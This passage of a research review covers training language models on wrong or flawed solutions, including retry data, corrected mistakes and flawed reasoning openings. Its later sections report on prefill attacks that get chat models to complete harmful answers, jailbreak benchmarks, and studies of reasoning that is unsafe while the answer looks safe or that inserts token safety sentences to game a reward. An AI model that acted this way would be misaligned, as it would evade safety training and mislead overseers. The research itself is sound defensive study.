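The method can also find useless steps in correct solutions. In one problem, Betty is saving for a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, so she still needs $5. The model's solution includes a false step, that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, but doesn't use it and reaches the right answer. The step got a low advantage because the model often made mistakes after writing it. Adding pairs that reject such steps further lowered the error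 rate on MATH at every dataset size. The approach also repaired much of the harm from the inserted misleading steps described in an earlier section, raising the damaged model's accuracy by more than 6%.

All of this depends on accurate estimates of the success rate. If the model happens to recover from a useless step in most of the sampled continuations, the step looks helpful and training makes it more common. The next round of estimates comes from a model that relies on the step even more.

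The starting model also has to fail often enough to reveal its weak points. Setlur and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which a small model finds a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its arms. Only the first move is hard, because the model can copy the rest of the path from the description of the network. Training on advantages worked well after 60 or 200 rounds of SFT but made no difference after 580. By then the model had memorised the training puzzles, so it succeeded from almost every point and the hard first move no longer stood out.

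### Writing plausible wrong solutions on purpose

A developer can train a second model to produce near misses instead of searching for them among a model's ordinary failures. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Their generator, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gets a reward of 1 for a properly formatted solution with a wrong answer, plus bonuses if the reasoning looks convincing. A right answer gets only a small bonus for coherent reasoning. The generator loses a point for bad formatting, because otherwise it could get the main reward by leaving out the answer.

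Two other models judge how convincing a solution is. Di and colleagues trained the first, a reward model, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Given a correct and an incorrect solution to the same MATH-500 problem, it picked the correct one 81% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4.1. They rounded each of its scores to one of 11 values to keep the generator from exploiting tiny differences. The second is a language model that checks whether the reasoning is relevant, consistent and free of repetition.

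They then used DPO to train three models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. The preferred responses were each model's own correct solutions, and the rejected ones came from the generator. For comparison, they also ran DPO with ordinary wrong solutions from rejection sampling, and SFT directly on wrong solutions. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because the published averages were calculated by dividing the sum of seven scores by eight.

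| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| Then DPO, ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO, plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Di and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but these figures show gains of only 0.3 to 0.6 points. They did get a gain of about 2 points in a separate experiment, where they applied DPO to the 7-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning first and its average rose from 40.3 to 42.3. The gains over reinforcement learning are small enough that they could be partly chance, and they vary by benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model gained almost 5 points on ARC and nearly 4 on the 2024 AIME, but scored lower on three of the other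 benchmarks.

The comparison between the two kinds of wrong solution is more convincing. Plausible solutions did better than ordinary ones on all three models, by 0.9 to 5.0 points, and the ordinary ones always made the model worse. But the two sets also differed in how they were produced, since a specially trained generator wrote one and rejection sampling supplied the other.

Some better evidence comes from training the generator with one part of its reward removed. In the experiment without prior reinforcement learning, removing the reward model's score lowered the average from 42.3 to 40.1, about where the model had started. The whole gain therefore seems to depend on making the wrong solutions convincing. Removing the requirement that answers be wrong lowered the average to 33.5. Without that requirement, the generator could produce correct solutions, and DPO then trained the model to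 avoid them.

The kinds of error also differed. A language model classified the errors in ordinary wrong solutions mostly as faulty logic, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow. It more often classified those in the plausible solutions as false facts or misremembered theorems within otherwise orderly reasoning. Di and colleagues also found that their reward model gave the plausible solutions almost the same scores as correct ones. This result is less informative than it seems because the generator had been trained to score highly on the same reward model.

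### When similarity helps and when it hurts

All of these results favour wrong answers that are similar to right ones, but in some cases described in the previous section, penalising a response similar to the right one made the right one less likely too. Much of this conflict arises because "similar" means different things in the two sets of results.

| Study | What the two answers have in common | Effect |
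|---|---|---|
| Hamdan and Yuret | Both are plausible answers to the question | Largest gain in accuracy |
| Setlur and colleagues | The same steps up to the pit, in the ideal version | Large gain in data efficiency |
| Di and colleagues | Similar format and apparent quality | Better than ordinary wrong solutions |
| Razin and colleagues | Similar hidden vectors inside the model | The preferred response can lose probability |
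| Deng and colleagues | Many of the same correct steps | Correct solutions gain less, or lose probability |

Hamdan and Yuret trained a separate model on the near misses, so these couldn't lower the right answer's probability during training. Their experiment is evidence that plausible wrong answers are the most informative, but not that a single model can safely learn from them through a negative gradient.

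Some correct steps appear in both right and wrong solutions, in Setlur and colleagues' preference pairs as well as Deng and colleagues' GRPO groups. When the two solutions in a preference pair have an identical opening, training neither rewards nor penalises the steps in it, but GRPO can penalise correct steps that appear mostly in wrong solutions.

In many of the pairs that Razin and colleagues found harmful, both responses were refusals, so the rejected one was not a near miss in Winston's sense. Penalising it is like telling Winston's program that a good arch is not an arch. Di and colleagues saw similar damage when they included correct solutions among the rejected responses. A useful near miss has to differ from the right answer in what makes it wrong, and the penalty has to fall on that difference.

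A model may still represent a real mistake almost exactly like the right answer. In the original problem about the rolls, a model that is bad at subtraction may do this with 8 and 7. Such a mistake is worth training on because the model can't yet distinguish it from the right answer, but for the same reason, lowering the probability of 8 may also lower that of 7. An extra SFT term on the right answer gives some protection, as in Razin and colleagues' tests. Cutting the wrong solution off at the pit may also help, since their measure of risk, CHES, tends to be lower for shorter rejected responses. Computing CHES for Di and colleagues' pairs would be an easy way to find out how often the most plausible mistakes are also the riskiest to penalise.

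## Mistakes followed at once by their correction

A wrong step can stay in the training text if a correction follows it, such as "No, 12 − 5 = 7" in the solution about the rolls. Ordinary SFT then makes the correction more likely, but it also makes the mistake more likely unless the developer masks it. Training on the correct step alone avoids that risk, so it isn't obvious why anyone should include the mistake.

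In a controlled experiment, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that including what they call retry data in training helped a great deal. In retry data, each wrong step is followed by a signal to go back and then the right step.

### Problems with known mistakes

Ye and colleagues needed to know for certain which steps were wrong, so they used a program to generate the problems and solutions. The problems, called iGSM, resemble grade-school word problems. Each one defines quantities in terms of other quantities, and the solver has to find an order in which to compute them. The arithmetic is easy because every number is a remainder after division by 23, but GPT-4o couldn't solve the problems once they took more than 10 operations.

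The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on. To make retry data, the program inserts this mistake before some of the steps. It names a quantity that the solver can't compute yet and then writes the token [BACK]. In this style, a solution to the problem about the rolls might read:

> Define rolls left at closing time as [BACK]. Define rolls sold in the morning as m; so m = 36. Define rolls left at lunch as r; so r = 48 − m = 12. Define rolls left at closing time as c; so c = r − 5 = 7.

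At a retry rate of 50%, half the steps are preceded by at least one error and a quarter by at least two, for an average of one error per step. These errors make the solutions longer, and Ye and colleagues kept the number of training tokens equal, so the models trained on retry data saw fewer problems.

They trained models from scratch on either a medium set, with up to 15 operations per problem, or a hard set, with up to 21, and tested them on longer problems too. The table shows percent accuracy on the longest problems, with the question placed last, and average accuracy across all tests.

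| Retry rate | Medium set, 23 operations | Hard set, 32 operations | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| 5% | 83.9 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 91.7 | 96.2 |
| 50% | 93.6 | 93.9 | 97.5 |
| 50%, errors masked | 94.8 | 96.2 | 97.7 |

Accuracy rose with the retry rate, and masking the errors made little difference.

### Why the model doesn't learn to err

At a retry rate of 20%, the training text continues with a correct step 80% of the time. A model that imitates this perfectly and then picks the most probable continuation will nearly always write a correct step. This holds even at a retry rate of 50%, because the errors are spread over many quantities. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a point in the solution has two correct next steps and eight possible errors, so each correct step has a probability of 0.25 and each error about 0.06. The same effect protected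 the models trained on partly random digits, described in an earlier section.

At a 20% error rate, a 12-step training solution contains three errors on average, but in its own solutions the trained model went back to correct itself fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems and without masking. At a 50% error rate it went back two to four times per problem, and masking reduced this. So masking can save some tokens at high error rates, but it isn't needed for accuracy.

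A mask also has to leave [BACK] in the loss. If it removed both the error and [BACK], the model would learn only to write correct steps, much as it does from clean data. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) computes the loss on the correct steps before an error and on the signal to go back after it, but not on the error itself. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that some earlier work on search left wrong branches unmasked and reported no harm, provided the overall mix of data was reasonable.

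This explains why the errors do little damage. They help partly because a model can often detect a mistake just after making it. Ye and colleagues took a model that had seen only correct solutions and trained a small classifier on its internal state at the point where it had just named a quantity. The classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether that quantity could be computed yet. On the much rarer steps where the model had made a mistake, the classifier detected it about 60% of the time.

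They then had the model rewrite any step the classifier flagged as wrong. This raised accuracy on the hardest medium problems from 78% to only about 80%, compared with 94% for retry data. Sampling a step again from the same probabilities often produces another wrong step.

A model trained only on correct solutions learns no way to act on a mistake it has detected. "Define rolls left at closing time as" is always followed by a variable name in those solutions, so a model that has named the wrong quantity can only carry on. Retry data adds [BACK] as a second possible continuation. It probably also teaches the model more about which steps depend on which, since each [BACK] marks a step that can't come yet. Correct solutions don't mark such steps, just as Gold's positive examples didn't show that a guess was too broad.

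However, the experiment covers only a narrow kind of mistake. The model abandons each wrong step after naming a quantity, before it has written a false equation or used one in later steps. An arithmetic error like "12 − 5 = 8" is harder to detect because the model has to redo the subtraction.

### Making mistakes out of later steps

Nobody has a program that supplies guaranteed errors for problems that weren't generated by a program. Ye and colleagues therefore tried a simple substitute that requires no understanding of the problem. They took a random later step from the same solution, inserted it too early and followed it with [BACK]. Some of these "fake mistakes" aren't mistakes, because the solver could already have computed the later step.

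At a rate of 10%, fake mistakes worked nearly as well as real ones, with an average of 95.5% across all tests. At 50%, the average dropped to 74.6%, far below the 91.8% from clean data. Masking the fake mistakes didn't help, so the model probably wasn't just imitating them. More likely, [BACK] came after good steps too often in the training text, which made it an unreliable signal.

In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a practical task, translating questions into the database language SQL. They had GPT-4o write out reasoning steps for about 9,000 queries, inserted steps from later in the reasoning as errors, and trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model. When the model was trained on error-free steps, 54.7% of its queries returned the right result. When errors were inserted before 20% of the steps, this rose to 58.7%. Training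 with errors beat error-free training overall at every frequency of errors they tried, but results on the most difficult questions improved at some frequencies and worsened at others.

They argue that the model had learned to correct itself, because it was less confident in the tokens just before a [BACK] than in those after it. But the errors in the training data were chosen at random, so a model that merely imitated them would also be less confident there. The higher accuracy is better evidence that the model learned to correct itself.

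### Adding corrections by fine-tuning

Most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained, and many adapt it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Ye and colleagues found that this didn't work with retry data. They started from a model pretrained on clean solutions and used a retry rate of 20%:

| Training on retry data | Medium set, 23 operations |
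|---|---|
| None | 77.7 |
| Smallest LoRA | 63.3 |
| Smallest LoRA, errors masked | 74.3 |
| Largest LoRA, errors masked | 79.1 |
| All weights | 88.3 |
| From the start of pretraining | 91.6 |

Masking does matter here. A small LoRA apparently has enough capacity to learn the errors but not to learn how to recover from them. Training all the weights worked, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should include mistakes followed by their corrections in the pretraining data.

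Raczkowska and colleagues also report that LoRA fails, since their best LoRA model reached only 50.1%. But they compared it with the model fully fine-tuned on clean data, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of LoRA.

Older work did get gains from low-rank fine-tuning. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected wrong solutions from several models and had GPT-4 identify the first wrong step, explain it and finish the solution correctly. They put the wrong solution in the prompt and the correction in the response, so the loss never covered the mistake. They then fine-tuned five Llama models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary correct solutions, using a memory-saving form of LoRA.

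Training on the corrections raised scores in all 25 combinations of model and task, by 0.3 to 4.6 points. When An and colleagues held the number of training tokens equal, Llama 2 70B scored 83.5% on GSM8K with corrections and 82.1% without. The difference is about 18 problems, and they reported the best of 20 saved versions of each model, so the improvement across all 25 combinations is more convincing than the size of any single gain.

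These models wrote no corrections during the tests, so the gain must have come from better first attempts, perhaps because explaining an error teaches something about the maths. This may be why LoRA was enough, as the models didn't have to learn to interrupt their own solutions. But training all the weights worked better than LoRA once An and colleagues added more correction data.

In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) moved the correction back into the solution. They cut off a wrong solution right after its first wrong step, added a sentence or two explaining the error, and continued with either a repaired step or a fresh start. Some mistakes came from Llama-3-8B, the main model they trained. They prompted GPT-4o to write others, following the mix of error types that Llama tended to make. Sampling at a high temperature instead, which makes unlikely tokens more common, mostly added nonsense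 that Llama would never normally write.

Pan and colleagues report average gains of up to 13.3% over other training methods. Plain SFT was at a disadvantage because it used only the roughly 15,000 solutions that come with GSM8K and MATH, while their method used 89,000 texts largely written by GPT-4o. They did match the amount of data and the teacher model for one competing method. They also found that plain SFT made some types of error more common even as accuracy rose, whereas training on their data consistently reduced the main types.

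### Planted mistakes and a model's own

Pan and colleagues were careful to match the model's real mistakes, but matching them may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The loss covered everything except the errors.

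Multiplication accuracy rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two of the models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. Wu and colleagues then gave the trained models solutions that stopped just after an error. They compared planted errors with errors made by a normally fine-tuned version of the same model.

| Model and task | Recognised, planted errors | Recognised, natural errors |
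|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the last case, the model corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. When a model detected an error but didn't fix it, it almost always repeated the wrong step.

The planted errors resembled natural ones. For multiplication, at least 95% of the natural errors also appeared among 10,000 planted ones. But planted errors appear at random places, including steps the model would have got right. At those steps, the planted result conflicts with the model's own calculation, so it is easy to spot. A natural error appears where the model's calculation goes wrong, so checking it by the same calculation gives the same wrong result. This would explain the missed errors and the repeated ones. It would also explain why Ye and colleagues had more success.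 Naming a quantity too early doesn't depend on a faulty calculation, and their classifier showed that the model could often detect it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It measures a "blind spot", a model's failure to correct an error in its own text that it would correct in a user's message. Fine-tuning on text with errors and their corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. However, the benchmark uses planted errors, which Wu and colleagues' models also handled well.

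More practice at correcting mistakes can leave the success rate of corrections unchanged. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data with between 10% and 90% corrected answers, masking the mistakes, and then disrupted its answers by altering its internal activations. Models trained on a higher share of corrections started again more often, but the share of new attempts that improved on the first stayed flat.

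A natural remedy is to train on the model's own failures. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) let a model explore a puzzle while a program checked each move. When the model reached a dead end, they turned the failed branch into a training example, with the wrong moves only as context and a return to an earlier point as the target.

Compared with fine-tuning on correct solutions alone, this raised the share of solved 4×4 Sudokus by 17 to 18 points and the share of solved block-stacking problems by 13. It added 72.7 points on a maze-like task, but in that task the model sees only the exits from its current position, so it can't avoid some dead ends and can't learn from correct paths how to handle them. The new training data also included valid moves that the model had found on its own, so the failures don't account for the whole gain. The Sudoku models were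 trained with low-rank fine-tuning, which suggests that Ye and colleagues' negative result doesn't hold for every form of correction.

The method also deletes the failed branch from the text when the model goes back. Separate evidence that this helps comes from *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), in which researchers removed a failed branch from wrong solutions by two large reasoning models and had the models continue from there. The chance of reaching the right answer rose by roughly 8% to 14%. Replacing the branch with a short summary helped less. A correction written after a mistake doesn't fully cancel the mistake's influence on later steps.

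In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own mistakes as it trains, and some researchers now use SFT on corrected mistakes only to prepare for that stage. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that after SFT, a model's second attempts stayed close to its first. *S²R* (2025) therefore fine-tunes a model on its own failed attempts, each with a note that it is wrong, followed by a correct solution. The model then learns to correct itself effectively during reinforcement learning.

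### Long traces and needless corrections

Reasoning models already write "Wait" and check their answers at length, and developers train smaller models on their reasoning traces. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every possible final answer in the traces of eight reasoning models to find out how much the checking contributes. Over 90% of the passages after the first answer confirmed the previous answer, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

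They then fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after anywhere from one to six answers, with equal numbers of tokens. Accuracy was about 4 points higher after training on the longest traces than on the shortest, but 3.75 points of that came from better first answers. The extra checking that the models learned added 0.3 points and used over 5,600 more tokens per problem.

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of traces in which the model had replaced a wrong answer with the right one. For each of 6,000 problems, they had one such trace and one in which every answer was right.

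| Share of traces with a corrected answer | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Chance that the answer after a wrong one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 27.3 | 5.8% |
| 100% | 26.6 | 5.3% |

The corrected answers made no difference, and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same result. Kang and colleagues counted only changes to a final answer, so this does not necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues. A trace with no such change can still contain a wrong intermediate step that the model fixes immediately, which is closer to retry data. The experiment shows that correcting a complete wrong answer adds little to such traces, but it does not show whether small corrections help.

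Models clearly learn to write corrections that accomplish nothing. *FoE* (2026) classified how Qwen3-8B responded to errors in its own reasoning. Up to its first solution, 67.1% of responses fixed the error, while 32.4% were fake corrections, which changed the wording but kept reasoning from the error. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake corrections and 31.1% left the error alone. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that when the reasoning model QwQ checked its finished answers, it fixed none of the wrong ones and made three right ones wrong. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes staged self-correction as a stylistic tic in models' ordinary prose as well.

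None of these results shows that training on corrected mistakes caused the habit. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found some self-correction in models partway through training on ordinary web text, without any special data. There is less evidence for a habit of making needless mistakes than for one of making needless checks. The closest evidence is from Ye and colleagues, whose model at a 50% retry rate went back two to four times per problem, and did so less when they masked the errors. The unmasked model had therefore copied some of its mistakes from the data, although it still solved more problems than the model that had never seen a mistake.

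## Flawed openings that the model must recover from

A developer can supply a mistake and train the model only on what comes next, with little risk that the model copies the mistake. Researchers call text placed at the start of a model's reasoning or answer a prefill. In the problem about the rolls, the prefill could be "Three quarters of 48 is 36, so 36 rolls are left." The model writes the rest and is rewarded only if it recovers from the error and reaches 7. The prefill is excluded from the loss, whereas the errors in retry data are usually included.

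### Safety training that stops at the first words

An early version of this idea comes from safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that a chat model's safety depended heavily on how its answer began. Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Before safety training, the same model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

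Safety training can therefore appear to work while changing little beyond the first few words. For a request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$,

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. If training pushes the first factor close to 0, the product is close to 0 even if the second factor stays at 1. Such a model never gives the harmful answer from a clean start, but completes it whenever someone supplies the beginning. Llama-2-7B-Chat did so 51.5% of the time after 10 tokens of a harmful answer.

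The usual training methods rarely teach a model to recover from a bad start. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets little practice in recovering from a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues supplied the practice with what they called safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer and a refusal $r$, with the loss only on the refusal:

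$$L = -\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Half the time *k* was 0, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training data combined 256 such examples with ordinary requests on which the model imitated its own earlier answers. This training reduced the rate of harmful completions from 42.1% to 2.8% when 5 tokens were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were supplied. The model became only slightly less useful on ordinary requests.

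### Reasoning models follow the opening they are given

Reasoning models can reconsider before they answer, which might make them safer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested this by starting each model's reasoning with the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. They used 313 harmful requests and measured the percentage of final responses that GPT-4o judged safe. The first four models in the table, and the two that supplied the openings, learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

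| Model | Own opening | Opening from the least safe model (1.5B) | Opening from the safest DeepSeek model (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

The unsafe opening lowered the average of the first four from 58.4% to 37.1%, a relative drop of 36.4%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking was safer than both models that supplied the openings, so either opening made it less safe.

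The pattern also appeared in maths. An opening from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 89.8% to 82.8%, and an opening from the larger model raised the smaller one's score from 77.8% to 91.2%. The increase is weaker evidence that models follow whatever they are given, because 200 words from a strong model may already contain much of the solution.

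### RECAP

Peng and colleagues then trained models to recover, using a method they call RECAP (robust safety alignment via counter-aligned prefilling):

1. For each harmful request, a 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training writes five reasoning traces. A safety classifier picks out an unsafe one, and its first 500 words become the opening.
2. Some harmless requests sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. For these, the researchers fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter model until it refuses far too often, and take the openings from its reasoning.
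3. Half of the requests get an opening and half start clean. The model in training writes 16 continuations to each, finishing the reasoning and then giving a final response.
4. The reward depends only on the final response, which has to be safe for a harmful request and helpful for a harmless one. Following the opening earns a low reward in both cases.
5. The update covers only the tokens that the model wrote itself.

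Leaving the opening out of the update probably matters less here than in SFT, because all 16 continuations share the opening and the updates on it would largely cancel out. Unlike training on penalised mistakes alone, RECAP doesn't lower the flawed text's probability.

The training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems without openings. Peng and colleagues trained the Llama 8B and Qwen 14B models from the table above. For comparison, they also trained both on the same prompts without openings, using DAPO, the GRPO variant that RECAP builds on. Two of the tests, WildJailbreak and Fortress, contain jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around safety training.

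| Test (percent) | 8B, DAPO | 8B, RECAP | 14B, DAPO | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, direct harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Safe, same requests with an unsafe opening | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Safe, WildJailbreak | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Safe, Fortress | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Helpful, XSTest | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Helpful, harmless Fortress requests | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
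| Correct, MATH-500 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

Peng and colleagues report average relative gains over DAPO of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% in helpfulness, or about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain on direct harmful requests comes from the test with an unsafe opening, because DAPO left little room for improvement from a clean start. Maths scores stayed level or rose slightly.

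The gain on jailbreaks is more surprising because those tests don't supply a flawed opening. A likely reason is that a jailbreak can lead the model to produce unsafe reasoning, which it must then recover from in the same way. On WildJailbreak, the model trained with RECAP reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for DAPO.

### How much of the data should be flawed

In separate runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests that had an opening and the length of that opening.

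| Setting | Safe, with an unsafe opening | Safe, WildJailbreak | Helpful, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No openings | 87.5 | 69.2 | 90.4 |
| 25% of harmful requests | 95.2 | 67.2 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 92.0 |
| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 89.8 |
| Openings of 100 words | 93.0 | 73.9 | 92.4 |
| 300 words | 96.8 | 79.5 | 92.0 |
| 500 words | 98.4 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| 700 words | 97.1 | 80.6 | 86.8 |

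When every harmful request had a flawed opening, the model never practised starting safe reasoning by itself, and it did worse on WildJailbreak than when 75% had one. The researchers chose 50% as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness, though 75% looks at least as good in these figures. Helpfulness fell noticeably when the openings were 700 words long. Safety also fell on WildJailbreak but kept rising on Fortress, so the best length is less certain.

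The openings helped only when they were flawed. In another comparison, the model scored 89.5% on WildJailbreak after training with unsafe openings, 63.4% with none and 33.9% with safe ones. A model that starts from safe reasoning can earn its reward by continuing it, so it doesn't have to learn to produce that reasoning itself. Even on direct harmful requests, the model trained with safe openings scored 71.9%, compared with 97.4% for the one trained without openings.

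### Flawed openings as a way to set difficulty

Flawed openings also help in maths, where they can also make problems the model nearly always solves useful for training again. In reinforcement learning, a problem provides no learning signal if all the attempts at it earn the same reward. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 of its attempts will be right in about 85% of cases. The strength of the signal depends on the standard deviation of the reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where *p* is the chance of success. This standard deviation is 0.10 when the model succeeds 99% of the time and peaks at 0.50 when it succeeds half the time.

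In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used flawed openings to get more out of easy problems. They took 2,147 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they cut off one of the few wrong attempts at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% when it was trained on the same problems without the flawed openings.

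However, training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems gave 44.0%, so most of the benefit may come from making the problems hard enough again, by any method. The model also got better at recovering from misleading openings, but correct openings helped it less than before. This makes sense because every opening in its training was wrong, so departing from the opening always helped.

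Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, made the difficulty adjustable during training. Their openings come from a weaker model's wrong solutions, and each problem has its own setting ρ for the share of the wrong solution to reveal:

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + 0.2\,(a - 0.75)$$

Here *a* is the share of 16 attempts that recovered, and ρ stays between 0 and 0.5. If 15 attempts recover, the next opening includes almost 4 percentage points more of the wrong solution.

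In one problem, a school has 150 to 200 students, who divide equally into six sections when one is absent, and the model must find the sum of all possible enrolments. The opening correctly writes the enrolment as 6*k* + 1, but then tries values haphazardly and finds only 193 and 199. The trained model keeps the formula, works out that *k* runs from 25 to 33, and adds the nine possible enrolments to get 1,575.

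| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 26.6 |
| GRPO, clean starts | 39.6 |
| GRPO, correct openings | 36.6 |
| Flawed openings, always 20% of the wrong solution | 40.1 |
| Random tokens, adjusted length | 40.5 |
| Flawed openings, adjusted length | 42.2 |

Training with correct openings did worse than training with none, as in RECAP. But flawed openings of a fixed length improved on GRPO by only half a point, and random tokens improved on it by nearly a point. Much of the gain therefore depended on controlling the difficulty. The trained model's responses were also almost twice as long as GRPO's during training, which may account for part of the improvement.

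Xu, Xiao and colleagues found a larger effect on household tasks in a text-based simulator. The weaker model takes the first few actions, and the trained model has to finish the task. The success rate rose from 80.7% to 96.3% in familiar rooms and from 79.9% to 88.1% in new ones.

*Reflective Recovery* (2026) has the same aim but turns wrong traces into fine-tuning data instead of using reinforcement learning. It argues that gains from training on correct solutions alone level off because the model lacks practice in recovering from errors.

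### Flawed solutions as help

A flawed solution can also make a problem easier. In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 69,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 that an answer checker had marked wrong. They put a whole failed solution in the prompt and asked a weaker model to find the errors, repair them and solve the problem. The weaker model did better with the failed solution than without it. During training, the researchers gradually replaced these prompts with the problem alone so that the model wouldn't come to depend on them.

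Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to recover from flawed openings raised its average on six maths benchmarks from 37.0% to 42.4% with GRPO, and from 38.4% to 43.5% with DAPO. Its average on three tests from other subjects rose even more, from 20.9% to 40.0% with GRPO. Bi and colleagues credit the model's new habit of checking and repairing its work. But most of that increase comes from ARC, where the GRPO baseline had scored 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Some of the rise to 65.4% probably comes from giving answers in a form the scoring program can read.

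The source of the mistakes also mattered. DeepSeek-R1's failures helped a good deal and the trained model's own failures helped a little, while a weaker model's failures made answers worse. Xu, Xiao and colleagues had found a weaker model's failures more useful than the trained model's own. The two results are compatible if the failures serve different purposes. A failed solution to a problem that is too hard helps through its correct steps, so it should come from a strong model, whereas a flawed opening to a problem that is too easy only has to make the problem harder.

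In Bi and colleagues' tests, correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 improved performance at first, but then training collapsed. A finished solution leaves the model little to work out, as did the safe openings in Peng and colleagues' comparison.

### Judges, stronger models and unfamiliar flaws

RECAP relies on automatic judges to score the final response, so a model could learn to score well without becoming safer. To check for this, Peng and colleagues had three people re-score 250 responses. These raters judged 92.8% of RECAP's responses safe and 82.0% of DAPO's, close to the figures from three automatic judges.

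But those judges see only the response. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that such a reward does little to make the reasoning safe. They measured how often a model's reasoning and its answer differed in safety. For a Qwen3-8B model trained on DeepSeek's traces, a harmful opening raised the rate of such mismatches from 2.6% to 33.2%, mostly because the reasoning became unsafe while the answer stayed safe. Their method keeps RECAP's flawed openings and adds a reward for safe reasoning. They count a trace as safe if even one sentence recognises the harm and turns away from it, so a model might learn to insert such a sentence just to earn the reward.

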